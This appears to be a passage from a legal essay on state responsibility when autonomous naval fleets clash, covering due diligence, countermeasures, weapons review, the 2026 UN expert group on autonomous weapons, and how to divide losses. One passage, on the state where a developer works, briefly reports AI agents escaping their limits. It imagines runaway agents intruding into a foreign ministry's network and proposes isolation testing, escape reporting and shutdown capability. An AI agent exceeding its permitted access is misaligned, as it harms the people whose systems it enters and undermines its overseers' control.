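IHL applies once there is an armed conflict, regardless of who is to blame for it under the Charter. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 share an Article 2, which applies them to any armed conflict between states that have joined them, but none of them defines "armed conflict". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes these treaties, treats the existence of an armed conflict as a question of fact. According to the ICRC's *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024), there can be an armed conflict even if neither state declares or recognises a war. The ICRC also cites its 1952 commentary, which explains that the drafters avoided the word "war" because a state can always pretend that a hostile act was only police action or self-defence.

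On the widest reading of "armed conflict", a single shot between states is enough to start one. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the *Tadić* case that an armed conflict exists "whenever there is a resort to armed force between States", and according to a commentary on the First Additional Protocol, neither the length of the fighting nor the amount of slaughter makes a difference. Askary and Hosseinnejad (2026) call this "first shot" reading dominant but reject it for the targeted killing of military personnel on a third state's territory, because they think it conflicts with the purpose of the Conventions. *Confuse the law, protect the aggressor* criticizes the wide reading more generally, objecting that the ICRC's commentary relies on other writers' statements and offers no evidence that every physical use of force is an armed conflict in the legal sense.

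The ICRC's newer commentary on Article 2 makes its own exception for situations that result from a mistake or from individuals exceeding their authority, provided the state concerned does not endorse what happened. The Indian missile fits this exception well, because India called the launch an accident, disowned it and punished the officers.

The exception fits the two fleets badly. No one exceeded their orders, and the navies' failure to expect each other is quite different from a missile launching by accident. The exception would also no longer apply if B said that it sank A's fleet in self-defence, because B would then be endorsing the act. B may avoid an armed conflict by calling the sinking a mistake, but that would weaken its claim that the force was necessary.

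If an armed conflict exists, the Conventions protect anyone whom either navy captures or wounds. But IHL also treats the enemy's armed forces as lawful targets, so each state's crewed warships elsewhere would become military objectives for the other. The Charter would still forbid most attacks on them, though a commander told that "the law of war now applies" may not distinguish between the two bodies of law. For a brief clash between machines that both governments want to end, the ICRC's exception seems the better rule, and a court could extend it to systems that worked as built if both states promptly disown the exchange.

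### Countermeasures

A still has a claim against B and may want to press it with countermeasures. It might break obligations to B by suspending a fisheries agreement or freezing B's state funds until B agrees to pay for the fleet and change its response rules. Because countermeasures are meant to make B comply, not to punish it, A must choose measures that are reversible where possible, keep them in proportion to its injury, and stop once B has complied. Article 50 of the ILC Articles bars countermeasures that involve the threat or use of force.

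Before taking measures against B, A must normally ask B to meet its obligations, then announce its decision to act and offer to negotiate. A may skip the announcement for urgent measures needed to preserve its rights, such as freezing funds that B could move overnight. Software that hacks back the moment it detects an intrusion would have trouble meeting even this relaxed procedure, because it doesn't ask B to meet its obligations or offer to negotiate.

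The main risk for a state taking countermeasures is that it has the facts wrong. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that acts on its own assessment may be responsible for wrongful conduct if that assessment proves incorrect. Good faith is no defence. If a tribunal later found that B had acted lawfully, or that a third state's vehicles had fired the missiles, A would be liable to B for freezing its funds. This is stricter than the lenient reading of self-defence, under which a reasonable error about an attack would excuse firing missiles. It would be odd for the law to excuse an honest mistake that leads a state to sink a fleet but not one that leads it to freeze funds, which is an argument for the strict reading of the Charter.

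A's allies may be barred from taking countermeasures on its behalf. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice rejected collective countermeasures against an armed intervention. The ILC Articles later left open what states other than the injured one may do.

### Agreements to prevent the second shot

States have dealt with a similar problem before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, whose warships had been harassing each other for years, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required ships to keep clear of each other and signal their intentions, and it banned simulated attacks. The two navies met every year to review the incidents that still occurred.

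In 2021 the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an equivalent for autonomous systems. Such an agreement could set minimum distances, mark out areas that armed autonomous vehicles must avoid, and require states to tell each other about accidents. For A and B the most valuable term would be a shared signal, such as a sound that meant "warning, not an attack". But a vehicle that signals under water gives away its position, and an enemy could copy the signal to get close. Codes that prove who sent a signal would reduce the risk of copying, but the vehicle would still reveal its position.

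Hotlines are more useful in the hours after an incident than in the seconds during it. India and Pakistan had one between their military operations directorates in 2022, but it did not produce prompt notice. A hotline is useful for machines only if a rule keeps them from firing until somebody has had time to call. Leys suggests two such safeguards. A very low frequency radio link, which carries little data but reaches submerged craft, could signal to vehicles whether a state of hostilities exists. If they lost all contact, a timer would return them to a purely defensive setting after, say, 72 hours.

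By 2026 no two states were publicly known to have signed an incidents agreement for autonomous weapons. The broader declarations on military AI are not binding. At a summit in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not. Leys expects self-interest to restrain states more than enforcement does, because an unwanted war is so damaging. A navy needs no agreement to forbid its own vehicles from firing back immediately, and this rule protects it from escalation even if the other side adopts no such rule. But it needs the other side's cooperation to make a foreign machine understand its warnings.

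## The care states owe over their own systems and over companies

A can also argue that B took too little care before and after it put armed machines to sea. The lack of care would itself be the breach, so A could win even if the machine's sinking of its fleet was not attributable to B, or was a reasonable error that broke no rule on the use of force.

Suppose again that B gives its vehicles to a militia, which uses them to sink A's fleet. The sinking is probably the militia's act, but A can complain that B handed over the weapons and did nothing to restrict their use. In the case of the navy whose fleet malfunctioned and sank two warships, the lenient reading of the Charter might excuse the sinking if the navy's officers had tested the fleet well. But if they noticed the fault and waited a day before warning other ships, the delay would still be a separate failure.

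Whether a breach requires harm depends on the duty. Under Article 14 of the ILC Articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event happens. But a state can breach a duty to take a particular step without causing harm. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along the San Juan River without first assessing the environmental impact, although Nicaragua, which is sovereign over the river, had not proved significant harm. By the same logic, a navy that skips a required legal review is in breach even before its vehicles leave port.

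### Smelter fumes, naval mines and the climate

The modern duty of care between states began with a case about air pollution. A lead and zinc smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, gave off sulphur dioxide that drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. A private company ran the smelter, but the United States brought its claim against Canada. In 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is of "serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing. They also required the smelter to limit its emissions and use instruments to record the gas.

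*Trail Smelter* shows that a state can be held responsible for harm done by a company even when the company's acts do not count as the state's own. It is less useful for deciding how much a state must do to prevent such harm, because Canada had agreed beforehand to pay for whatever damage the arbitrators found.

The *Corfu Channel* case arose after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters between the mainland and the island of Corfu on 22 October 1946, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice refused to presume that Albania knew about them merely because it controlled the waters. But the court accepted that a victim who cannot investigate on another state's territory may rely more freely on indirect evidence, provided it leaves no room for reasonable doubt.

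The court found that Albania must have known about the mines because it had been watching the channel closely, and naval experts who examined the coast concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying them. Even if Albania had learned of the mines only at the last moment, it could still have warned the British ships, which its lookouts had seen nearly two hours before the first explosion, but it did not.

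The court based the duty to warn on three principles. One is a state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" against the rights of others. This would not help A much, because B's vehicles were nowhere near B's territory. The other two, freedom of navigation and "elementary considerations of humanity", are not tied to territory. A fleet that fires on anything shooting in its direction endangers shipping somewhat as a minefield does, and B, unlike Albania, cannot deny knowing that the fleet was there.

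In 2001, the year it finished the ILC Articles, the International Law Commission also adopted separate articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. They cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant physical harm to other states, including a low probability of disastrous harm. The state must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or minimise the risk. It must authorise the activity in advance, assess the danger, notify states likely to be affected, and warn them immediately in an emergency. It may withhold data vital to its national security, but must share as much as it can in good faith.

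A clash between armed fleets fits the definition of risk quite well, and the Commission's commentary mentions harm to ships on the high seas. But the Commission was thinking mainly of industrial hazards, and few navies would accept a duty to notify neighbours before every patrol. The prevention articles are more useful for explaining what care involves. In its commentary, the Commission ties the degree of care to the degree of danger and expects states to keep up with technical change.

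The International Court of Justice applied that idea in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm extends to the climate, and that the standard of due diligence is "stringent" because the threat is serious and well established. A court should consider, among other things, the available science, the relevant international standards and the state's means.

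A could argue by analogy that armed machines also call for a stringent standard, since a clash between them could start a war. The danger is comparably serious, but the evidence is much thinner. The court had decades of assessments that governments had approved, whereas a judge considering escalation between machines would have a stock-market crash, some wargames and several official warnings. That record is enough to justify requiring a navy to investigate the danger, but it may not be enough to justify dictating every precaution.

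### A general duty or many particular ones

Lawyers still disagree about whether due diligence is a free-standing duty that every state owes in everything it does, or only a standard of effort that applies where a particular rule calls for it. If the duty is free-standing, A can plead that B failed to test its fleet. Otherwise A must first find a rule that required B to take care in that situation.

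The International Law Commission took up the question of due diligence in May 2025 and appointed one of its members, Penelope Ridings of New Zealand, as special rapporteur to prepare its drafts. Ridings (2024) traced the duty to nineteenth-century disputes about neutrality and the protection of foreigners in her proposal for the project, *La diligence due en droit international*. An earlier attempt at a general account had failed. In *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*, written for the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, French and Stephens (2014) asked whether different areas of law shared one understanding of the concept.

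Ridings's first report to the International Law Commission is dated 4 March 2026. According to the Commission's official guide to the project, *Due diligence in international law* (2026), the report reviews the material since the late nineteenth century, identifies the questions to examine and discusses what form the final text might take. It proposes no settled rule. When the Commission debated the report that summer, Mario Oyarzábal, an Argentine member, agreed with Ridings that it was too early to decide whether due diligence is a primary obligation or belongs among the rules of responsibility (*Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, 2026). He noted that most states in the climate proceedings had linked it to primary obligations. He also recalled that the International Law Association had discontinued its study group because it found no workable method for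 comparing different fields.

Oyarzábal suggested separating three ideas that courts often run together. The foundation is a broad rule that states must not allow harmful activities within their jurisdiction or control. Environmental law adds a more detailed duty of prevention, with a threshold of significant harm and a required impact assessment. Due diligence is the standard for judging whether a state has done enough to comply with that duty. He warned against simply copying environmental law into other fields, a caution relevant to applying the prevention articles to a navy. He also thought the first report had barely addressed whether the duty concerns territory and neighbours or how states should behave anywhere.

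In *‘Handle with Care’*, Coco and Dias (2024) treat due diligence as a flexible standard within a "patchwork" of protective duties, which avoids choosing between a general duty and particular ones. They argue that two of these duties, the *Corfu Channel* principle and the rule against transboundary harm, are general enough to cover AI. This seems the safer basis for a claim, because a court can apply it without waiting for the Commission. But no particular rule expressly requires a navy in peacetime to test its vehicles against foreign ones, so A would still have to derive that requirement from a broader duty.

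The law of the sea contains one such rule. States must have "due regard" for the interests of other users when they use the high seas or navigate the waters just outside a territorial sea. A and B both owed this duty where their fleets met. The duty is modest and does not specifically address software, but it does not depend on a war, a territory or an environmental threat.

### The state that sends the machines out

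A deploying state's most concrete duty is to review new weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This duty applies even in peacetime. The United States and Türkiye, among others, have not joined the Protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

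Military lawyers reviewing a weapon usually ask whether it can distinguish targets and whether it causes needless suffering. But Article 36 covers the Protocol and "any other rule of international law" that binds the state, which is wide enough to include the UN Charter. A reviewer who took those words literally would have asked whether B's vehicles, by returning fire at any incoming shot, could use force when there had been no armed attack. They plainly could, because ships fire warning shots. States have not generally read Article 36 this way, and A would have trouble showing that they must.

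A second difficulty is that, under the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, a review should cover a weapon's normal use but need not cover every possible misuse. Neither A nor B thought that meeting another unmanned fleet was part of normal use. That view becomes harder to defend as such fleets multiply, and such a meeting is not a misuse anyway. Retraining can also change how a vehicle behaves without changing anything an inspector would see. A review of last year's version is weak evidence about this year's, so the navy has to repeat the review when an update affects how the vehicle selects or engages targets.

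The IHL duty to take feasible precautions applies only in an armed conflict. It includes calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, which a commander cannot do after losing contact with a submerged vehicle. The precaution then has to be built into the mission in advance, for instance by setting a time after which the weapons switch off.

The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. Its drafters could not make mines distinguish merchant ships from warships, so they limited how long the mines stayed dangerous. A navy that cannot make its autonomous vehicles recognize warning shots can likewise limit how long those vehicles stay dangerous.

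A duty of care adds most to the rules on force when it comes to testing. The scholar who devised the two-fleet example proposed trials against an adversarial system, but was unsure whether ordinary reasonableness already requires them. Due diligence gives A an argument that it does. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that measures once diligent enough may no longer be so as knowledge improves, and that riskier activities call for more care. Oyarzábal makes the related point that better technology raises what a state ought to know. A navy that can build an autonomous fleet can usually also simulate a foreign one.

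B could have asked what would happen if a stranger fired a shot meant to miss, even though it could not test against A's vehicles because A kept their rules secret. Coco and Dias point out that autonomous weapons can be predictable in general terms even when nobody can tell which objects will trigger them in real conditions. Trials should therefore vary the stranger's behaviour and include acts that look hostile but are harmless. Even a long test series is weak evidence of care if it leaves out the obvious cases.

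The duty continues after launch. A navy that learns one of its vehicles has fired in error should recall or disable the others if it can, and warn anyone in their path. India's unarmed missile flew over Pakistan for about four minutes in 2022, which may have been too short a time for a useful warning. But India said nothing for about two days, and that silence is easier to criticise under *Corfu Channel* than the launch itself. However, Pakistan would have struggled to show that the silence caused any damage once the missile was down.

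### The state where the developer works

The oldest well-known case on the care a state owes over companies in its territory dates from the American Civil War, when a private shipyard near Liverpool built a warship, the *Alabama*, for the Confederacy. American officials gave the British government evidence of the ship's purpose, but the government was slow to act. The ship put to sea in July 1862 and destroyed dozens of merchant vessels. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva held that Britain had failed to use due diligence as a neutral state. They said the care required was in proportion to the risk that a neutral's failure would create for the warring sides, and they refused to accept weaknesses in British law as an excuse.

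A government without an AI law therefore cannot tell the victim of a company's runaway software that it had no power to intervene, if it could have given itself that power. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice added that a state must both pass rules and show some vigilance in enforcing them against public and private operators.

It is harder to say how much the host state has to know. Britain had a file of evidence about one ship, and the court found that Albania must have known of one minefield. A government today may know only that AI agents sometimes escape their limits, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, without knowing that a particular company's agents are inside a foreign ministry's network. Coco and Dias read *Corfu Channel* as covering both what a state knows and what it should know. In the *Bosnia Genocide* case, the court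 held that the duty to prevent genocide begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. But that duty comes from a treaty about the gravest of crimes, and a court might require more definite knowledge for a computer intrusion.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the host state must prevent harm or only stop it. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0 thought a state need not monitor its networks for hostile cyber operations, but must take feasible steps to end one once it knows about it. Some governments doubt that even this is binding law. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule of due diligence in cyberspace. But Coco and Dias report that Finland, France and the Netherlands have described due diligence as both a principle and an obligation.

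A duty that begins only when a state knows of an attack is nearly useless against software that can finish the attack in minutes, because by then the state can only help to clean up. The prevention articles fit advanced AI better, since they require authorisation and a risk assessment before the activity starts. The Tallinn experts had good reason to be cautious, because a duty to monitor all traffic would be expensive and would invite governments to spy on everyone. But a state can avoid most of the expense and spying by putting the burden on the small number of developers whose agents can attack networks. It could require them to test the agents in isolation, keep logs, report escapes at once and be able to shut the agents down. The government would then learn of the danger without monitoring private communications.

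If a state hires the company, the state's knowledge is easy to prove. The US program of August 2026 places private cyber operations under federal oversight, so if a contractor's agent strayed into a foreign government's server, officials could hardly claim they had no way to find out.

Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions commits states to respect the Conventions and "to ensure respect" for them in all circumstances. A state must make sure that its own forces comply. It must also try to get private persons under its authority to comply and, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, other states over which it has influence. A government that lets a company sell autonomous weapons to an ally would therefore have to follow how the ally uses them, and restrict updates and spare parts if the ally uses them unlawfully. Software suppliers have more leverage than arms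 makers once did, because a buyer usually depends on them for patches. The United States denies that common Article 1 creates a legal duty regarding other states' conduct.

Common Article 1 would not help A, because it concerns respect for the Geneva Conventions, and the sinking of an uncrewed fleet broke no rule of IHL. If B's vehicles had then hit hospital ships, the article would have required their supplier's government to act.

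### Vagueness, capacity and proof

Under a standard like "appropriate measures", an admiral cannot be sure which tests will satisfy a court years later. Oyarzábal sees the same tension in the Commission's work, where flexibility lets due diligence cover new dangers but states want certainty from a codified rule. Coco and Dias try to reduce the vagueness by listing measures: impact assessments, testing and training, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation. The list helps planners, but it would not settle a case in court, since two navies can both claim to have tested. The uncertainty will probably shrink only when states agree on technical standards or courts decide some cases.

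A fairer objection is that states differ in capacity. A poor state with one data centre cannot supervise it as a rich one could. Several members of the Commission want the standard to reflect what each state is able to do, and Oyarzábal agrees, provided that this does not make the duty wholly relative. But the Seabed Disputes Chamber held that rich and poor states that sponsor private seabed mining companies owe broadly the same care, because otherwise companies would move to whichever state asked least of them. An AI developer can move more easily than a mining ship, so the Chamber's reasoning applies at least as strongly to AI. The objection has little weight for a state that sends out its own armed fleet, since nobody obliges it to deploy a weapon it can't afford to test.

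In practice, the most serious obstacle is proving what a state knew. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice sent its own naval experts to inspect the Albanian coast. A state harmed by software cannot inspect a foreign developer's servers, and the state that can may classify the results. The judgment allows indirect evidence, but only if the inference leaves no reasonable doubt, and patterns of network traffic seldom meet that standard. Knowledge is easier to prove against a state that deployed the system, because its officials chose the response rules and a court can reasonably expect them to know what they approved.

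### What the UN expert group agreed

States have spent more than ten years discussing rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular arms through separate protocols. On 4 September 2026, its group of governmental experts on these systems, the GGE on LAWS, adopted by consensus a final report that contains elements for a possible instrument. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, questions the result in its subtitle, "Consensus Without Agreement?"

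The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft dated 18 December, included limits on the scale and duration of a system's operation, limits on significant self-modification, and the ability to deactivate a system in time. Drafts also provided for investigating incidents. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement by a coalition campaigning for a treaty, welcomed the principle that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. The draft measures would have helped A and B. A limit on duration shortens the time in which two fleets can meet, and a working shut-off lets an officer end an exchange that has begun, if the signal arrives in time.

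Campaigners thought the draft was too weak. In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, Acheson (2026) objected that the draft treated legal reviews and testing as recommendations, and worried about the word "significantly" in the passage on modification. That worry is reasonable because a series of small updates can turn a cautious response rule into an aggressive one. Stop Killer Robots (2026) insisted in *Box IV* that weapons review is already a legal duty under Article 36.

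The draft report changed before states adopted it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a version circulated in July and another dated 3 September, the day before adoption. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

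The exchanges on the last day show how the final text would apply to the two fleets. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose. A fleet built only for self-defence is therefore covered. The chair also distinguished a group of targets that the attackers have picked themselves from a class of targets within which the system chooses. B's instruction to defend against any object that shoots in its direction describes such a class.

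Türkiye then stated for the record that it took "must", wherever the text used it, including in the paragraph on legal reviews, to restate each state's existing obligations and create no new ones. It also understood that a paragraph on human control did not rule out autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". If other states share that view, B could argue that the text permits the rule that sank A's fleet, because someone at B's headquarters had authorised it.

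The group's work offers little on encounters between machines. When the chair presented the final report a week later, he described its main subjects as the definition, the application of IHL, human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility. All of these concern one system and the people who use it. The most promising element is a requirement that people be able to understand a system's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, since those circumstances could include a foreign fleet. The text also deals with the law that applies in armed conflict, whereas A and B were at peace when their vehicles met. A state could follow every element and still send out a fleet that starts a war, provided the fleet then fought that war lawfully.

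In November 2026 the parties to the CCW had to decide what to do with the report. A majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the convention works by consensus. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions at about two in the morning on the last night in Geneva. Russia objected, and by half past three the text proposed that states "elaborate" an instrument and no longer included the prohibitions.

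JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, under the final document, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Until they succeed, a claim like A's has to rest on the older duties.

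### What A and B failed to do

The story of the two fleets leaves some facts open, such as whether either navy carried out a legal review, so the omissions below are based only on the facts it gives. A court could hold most of them against the two states under the duty of due regard at sea, interpreted in light of *Corfu Channel*, but no court has yet done so in a case about machines.

State A:

- It never tried its vehicles against another unmanned fleet, or against a simulated one, although it was about to send them towards strangers.
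- It trained them to answer jamming with gunfire and gave them no milder signal to try first.
- It did not consider that a machine might fail to recognise a warning shot.
- It let them close in on and probe unknown vessels without requiring an officer's approval for the first shot.

State B:

- It also left other unmanned systems out of its trials.
- It built its vehicles without any way to recognise a warning shot. This is B's plainest failure, because crewed ships fire warning shots too, so B needed no knowledge of foreign robots to foresee one.
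- It did not make them wait, move away or contact an officer before returning fire, though they had no crew to protect.
- It set no limit on the reply, and its vehicles went on to sink the whole of A's fleet.
- It gave other navies no notice that its vehicles would fire on anything that shot in their direction.

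## Dividing the loss when two states contributed

If a tribunal upheld most of those complaints, it would find both states in breach and would then have to decide who pays for what. Suppose that A's fleet was worth $200 million. Suppose also that a missile fired by B missed A's vehicles and did $120 million of damage to a passing tanker owned by State C, which had done nothing wrong. B's vehicles would not have fired if A's had not shot first.

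### When a breach counts as the cause of a loss

A state can be responsible without having caused any damage. In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice said that responsibility requires only a wrongful act attributable to the state, "whether the act causes harm or not". Causation matters once the injured state asks for reparation, because there must be some damage to repair. If all of B's missiles had missed, A could still have won a ruling that B broke the law, but not compensation for sunken vehicles.

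For reparation, the court looks for "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage. Lawyers usually split this into two questions. Marques explains that factual causation depends on whether the harm would have occurred without the conduct, and legal causation depends on whether the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility.

Other tribunals have used different words for the required causal link. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, lists "sufficient causal link", "foreseeability" and "proximate cause" from investment disputes alone. In 2007, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission had to decide how much of a war's damage Eritrea had to compensate for because it started the war. The Commission found that the choice of wording often makes no difference. It chose proximate cause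 and gave weight to what the attacker should have foreseen.

The test can be hard to meet when the breach is a failure to act. In the *Bosnia Genocide* case, the International Court of Justice awarded no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the killings at Srebrenica, because it could not conclude that Serbia would have averted them had it complied with its duty. Likewise, if A complains that B never ran trials against another unmanned fleet, it would have to show that the trials would have exposed the problem and that B would then have fixed it. A should therefore base its claim on the rule that made B's vehicles return fire, since without that rule they would not have launched anything.

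The "but for" test is awkward here because both states' conduct passes it. There would have been no missiles without A's warning shots, and none without B's response rule. Under this test, each state caused the whole loss, so there is no reason to assign either a smaller share. The test also picks out too many causes, since A's sonar, B's jamming and each admiral's decision to send out a patrol were also necessary for the sinking.

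In other cases the "but for" test identifies too few causes. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which the United States and Iraq bomb the same Syrian hospital at the same moment, each with enough force to destroy it. The hospital would have been lost even if one of them had held back, so under the test neither caused the loss. The paper uses "concurrent" for such contributions and "cumulative" for those that do the damage only in combination, as in the clash between A and B.

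They describe two alternative tests for cumulative causes. The first is whether the wrongful conduct played more than a minimal role in producing the damage, and the second is whether it belonged to a set of contributions that were together sufficient to produce it. A and B each meet both tests for the sunken fleet.

A has a better argument about C's tanker, which is that B's barrage was so excessive that it broke the causal chain between a few warning shots and the damage. That argument might succeed if B's captain had deliberated before ordering the barrage. But B's vehicles reacted automatically, and A's navy had reason to expect that other fleets would include machines that shoot back. A's conduct caused the damage less directly than B's did, but the damage was foreseeable enough for C to have a reasonable case against both.

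### Many polluters, and two armies in one city

The climate opinion deals with a much harder causal problem, since nearly every state has contributed to global warming. The International Court of Justice said a claimant has to show that climate change caused a particular event or trend, which science can often establish, and then how far the resulting damage is due to a particular state's wrongful conduct. The court rejected some governments' argument that nobody could prove causation for such diffuse harm, and also other governments' view that it should presume causation.

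When several states contributed to the damage, each injured state may bring a claim against any state whose wrongful act led to it, without suing the others. C could therefore sue A alone. The court gave no rule for dividing the loss, saying only that tribunals must decide case by case. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, says that the opinion "sketches a pathway" for proving causation. That seems about right, as the court did not have to calculate any state's share.

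Responsibility for the clash at sea is easier to divide than responsibility for climate change in one respect, because only two states contributed and the events took minutes. But on emissions, the court was able to point out that scientists can calculate each state's total contribution, and there is no common unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide for comparing warning shots with missiles.

In 2022 the court dealt with an injury that had several causes, when it decided what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for its part in the war there from 1998 to 2003. Part of the claim concerned Kisangani, where Ugandan and Rwandan troops fought each other and killed Congolese civilians. The Kisangani claim is the closest precedent for C's position, though C lost a ship rather than people. The court ruled against Uganda even though Rwanda was not a party to the case.

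The court held that a state can still owe reparation when other causes contributed to the injury, and that the required causal link may vary with the rule broken and the nature of the injury. In Ituri, a district that Uganda had occupied, the court reversed the burden of proof, so Uganda had to show that a given injury there did not result from its failure to keep order as the occupying power. A might ask for the same reversal, since B may hold most of the surviving data, but the court based it on the special duties of an occupier, and B did not occupy any territory.

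In its 2022 judgment, the court recognised that one actor may sometimes have to make full reparation for an injury that several caused, while in other situations a court should allocate part of the responsibility to each. It did not explain how to tell the two kinds of situation apart. The climate opinion quotes this passage but replaces the first possibility with an ellipsis, so a reader who knows only the opinion could think that the court had recognised only the second.

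The final award did not explain this either. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion and received $325 million. The court awarded global sums for broad categories of damage and published no percentage for each army. Paparinskis notes in *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* that the judges held a variety of views on awarding a global sum. Congo's claim for damage to its whole economy failed because it had not shown a sufficiently direct and certain causal link. A claim by C for higher insurance costs along its coast after the clash might fail for the same reason.

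### Carelessness by the injured state

Under Article 39 of the ILC Articles, a tribunal setting reparation must take into account any wilful or negligent act or omission by which the injured state contributed to its own injury. The International Law Commission had in mind conduct that shows a lack of due care for one's own property or rights. The negligence need not be gross, and its effect on the award depends on how much it contributed to the damage.

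Article 39 does not require the injured state to have broken the law. If the tribunal adopts the strict reading of the Charter and accepts that warning shots are not a use of force, A might have done nothing unlawful. But A was still careless with its own fleet when it sent out vehicles that fire in response to noise, and B could ask for a reduction on that ground.

The same carelessness would not by itself give C a claim against A. C has a claim only if A breached a duty it owed to C, such as the duty of due regard for other users of the sea. If A breached no such duty, only B is responsible for the tanker. C was not at fault, so it could expect to recover its full $120 million from B. In its commentary, quoted by Nollkaemper and colleagues, the Commission says that international practice does not support reducing reparation because of concurrent causes, "except in cases of contributory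 fault".

### Whether each wrongdoer owes the whole

Suppose A and B both breached duties to C. In national law, "joint and several" liability means the victim can collect the full amount from any one wrongdoer, and the wrongdoers must then divide it among themselves. Under proportional liability, each owes only its own share.

Article 47 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) covers cases where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. The injured state may invoke the responsibility of each, but it may not recover more than its total damage. A state that pays keeps any right of recourse it has, meaning a right to recover part of the money from the others. The article does not settle how A and B should divide the loss, because it does not create a right of recourse and because they committed separate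 breaches, A with the shots and B with the missiles. For separate acts that lead to one injury, the International Law Commission's commentary says only that each state's responsibility depends on its own conduct and obligations.

The Guiding Principles of 2020, which a group of international lawyers drafted after a research project at the University of Amsterdam, go further. They cover cases where several wrongful acts contribute to an "indivisible injury", which cannot be divided into parts that each state caused alone. Under them, every responsible state owes full reparation unless its contribution was negligible, and a state that has paid in full can claim contributions from the others.

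Nollkaemper and colleagues justify this mainly by the position of the victim. Few victims can bring every wrongdoer before an international court, and it seems unfair to make them prove how much damage each one did when the wrongdoers together certainly did all of it. They also cite a good deal of practice:

- In *Corfu Channel*, Albania had to pay in full for the British losses although another state had laid the mines.
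- After the 1990 invasion of Kuwait, the UN Compensation Commission made Iraq pay in full for business losses that the trade embargo had also caused.
- In *Oil Platforms*, Judge Simma would have held Iran responsible for all the damage to American shipping interests, although it had not directly caused all of it. He considered joint and several liability a general principle of law.
- In a case that Nauru brought against Australia alone over the mining of its phosphate lands, which Australia had administered with Britain and New Zealand, Judge Shahabuddeen agreed that each of the three could be liable for the whole.

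This support is weaker than it looks. The two judges wrote separately, and the court never ruled on the point in Nauru's case because the parties settled. Australia agreed to pay A$107 million, and Britain and New Zealand later contributed A$12 million each. *Corfu Channel* is a better precedent, but the court there did not discuss how to divide the loss. In the *Eurotunnel* arbitration, over disorder around the French terminal of the Channel Tunnel, the arbitrators refused to infer joint and several liability merely from France and Britain's duty to cooperate. The International Law Commission also warned that terms like this come from different legal systems and that lawyers should apply analogies with care. Nollkaemper and colleagues say their principles do not separate existing law from proposals for developing it.

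Another objection is that it is unfair for A to pay C in full if no court can hear A's claim against B, because A then pays for B's fault as well as its own. States have accepted this risk in at least one treaty, the 1972 convention on damage from space objects. Under it, a third state that suffers damage when two other states' objects collide can claim full compensation from either.

The International Law Commission may eventually deal with the problem in its new project on compensation, for which Paparinskis is special rapporteur. According to the Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session* (2026), his first report, dated March 2026, reviews the existing rule on compensation, judicial decisions and state practice, and identifies questions for later work. The Commission debated the report that summer and asked its secretariat for a memorandum for the 2028 session.

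The project may not cover division among states. Paparinskis originally proposed to include damage with several causes or actors, and contribution by the injured party, but to leave out the part of the ILC Articles that contains Article 47. Paparinskis did note, however, that the presence of several wrongdoers may also affect what each owes.

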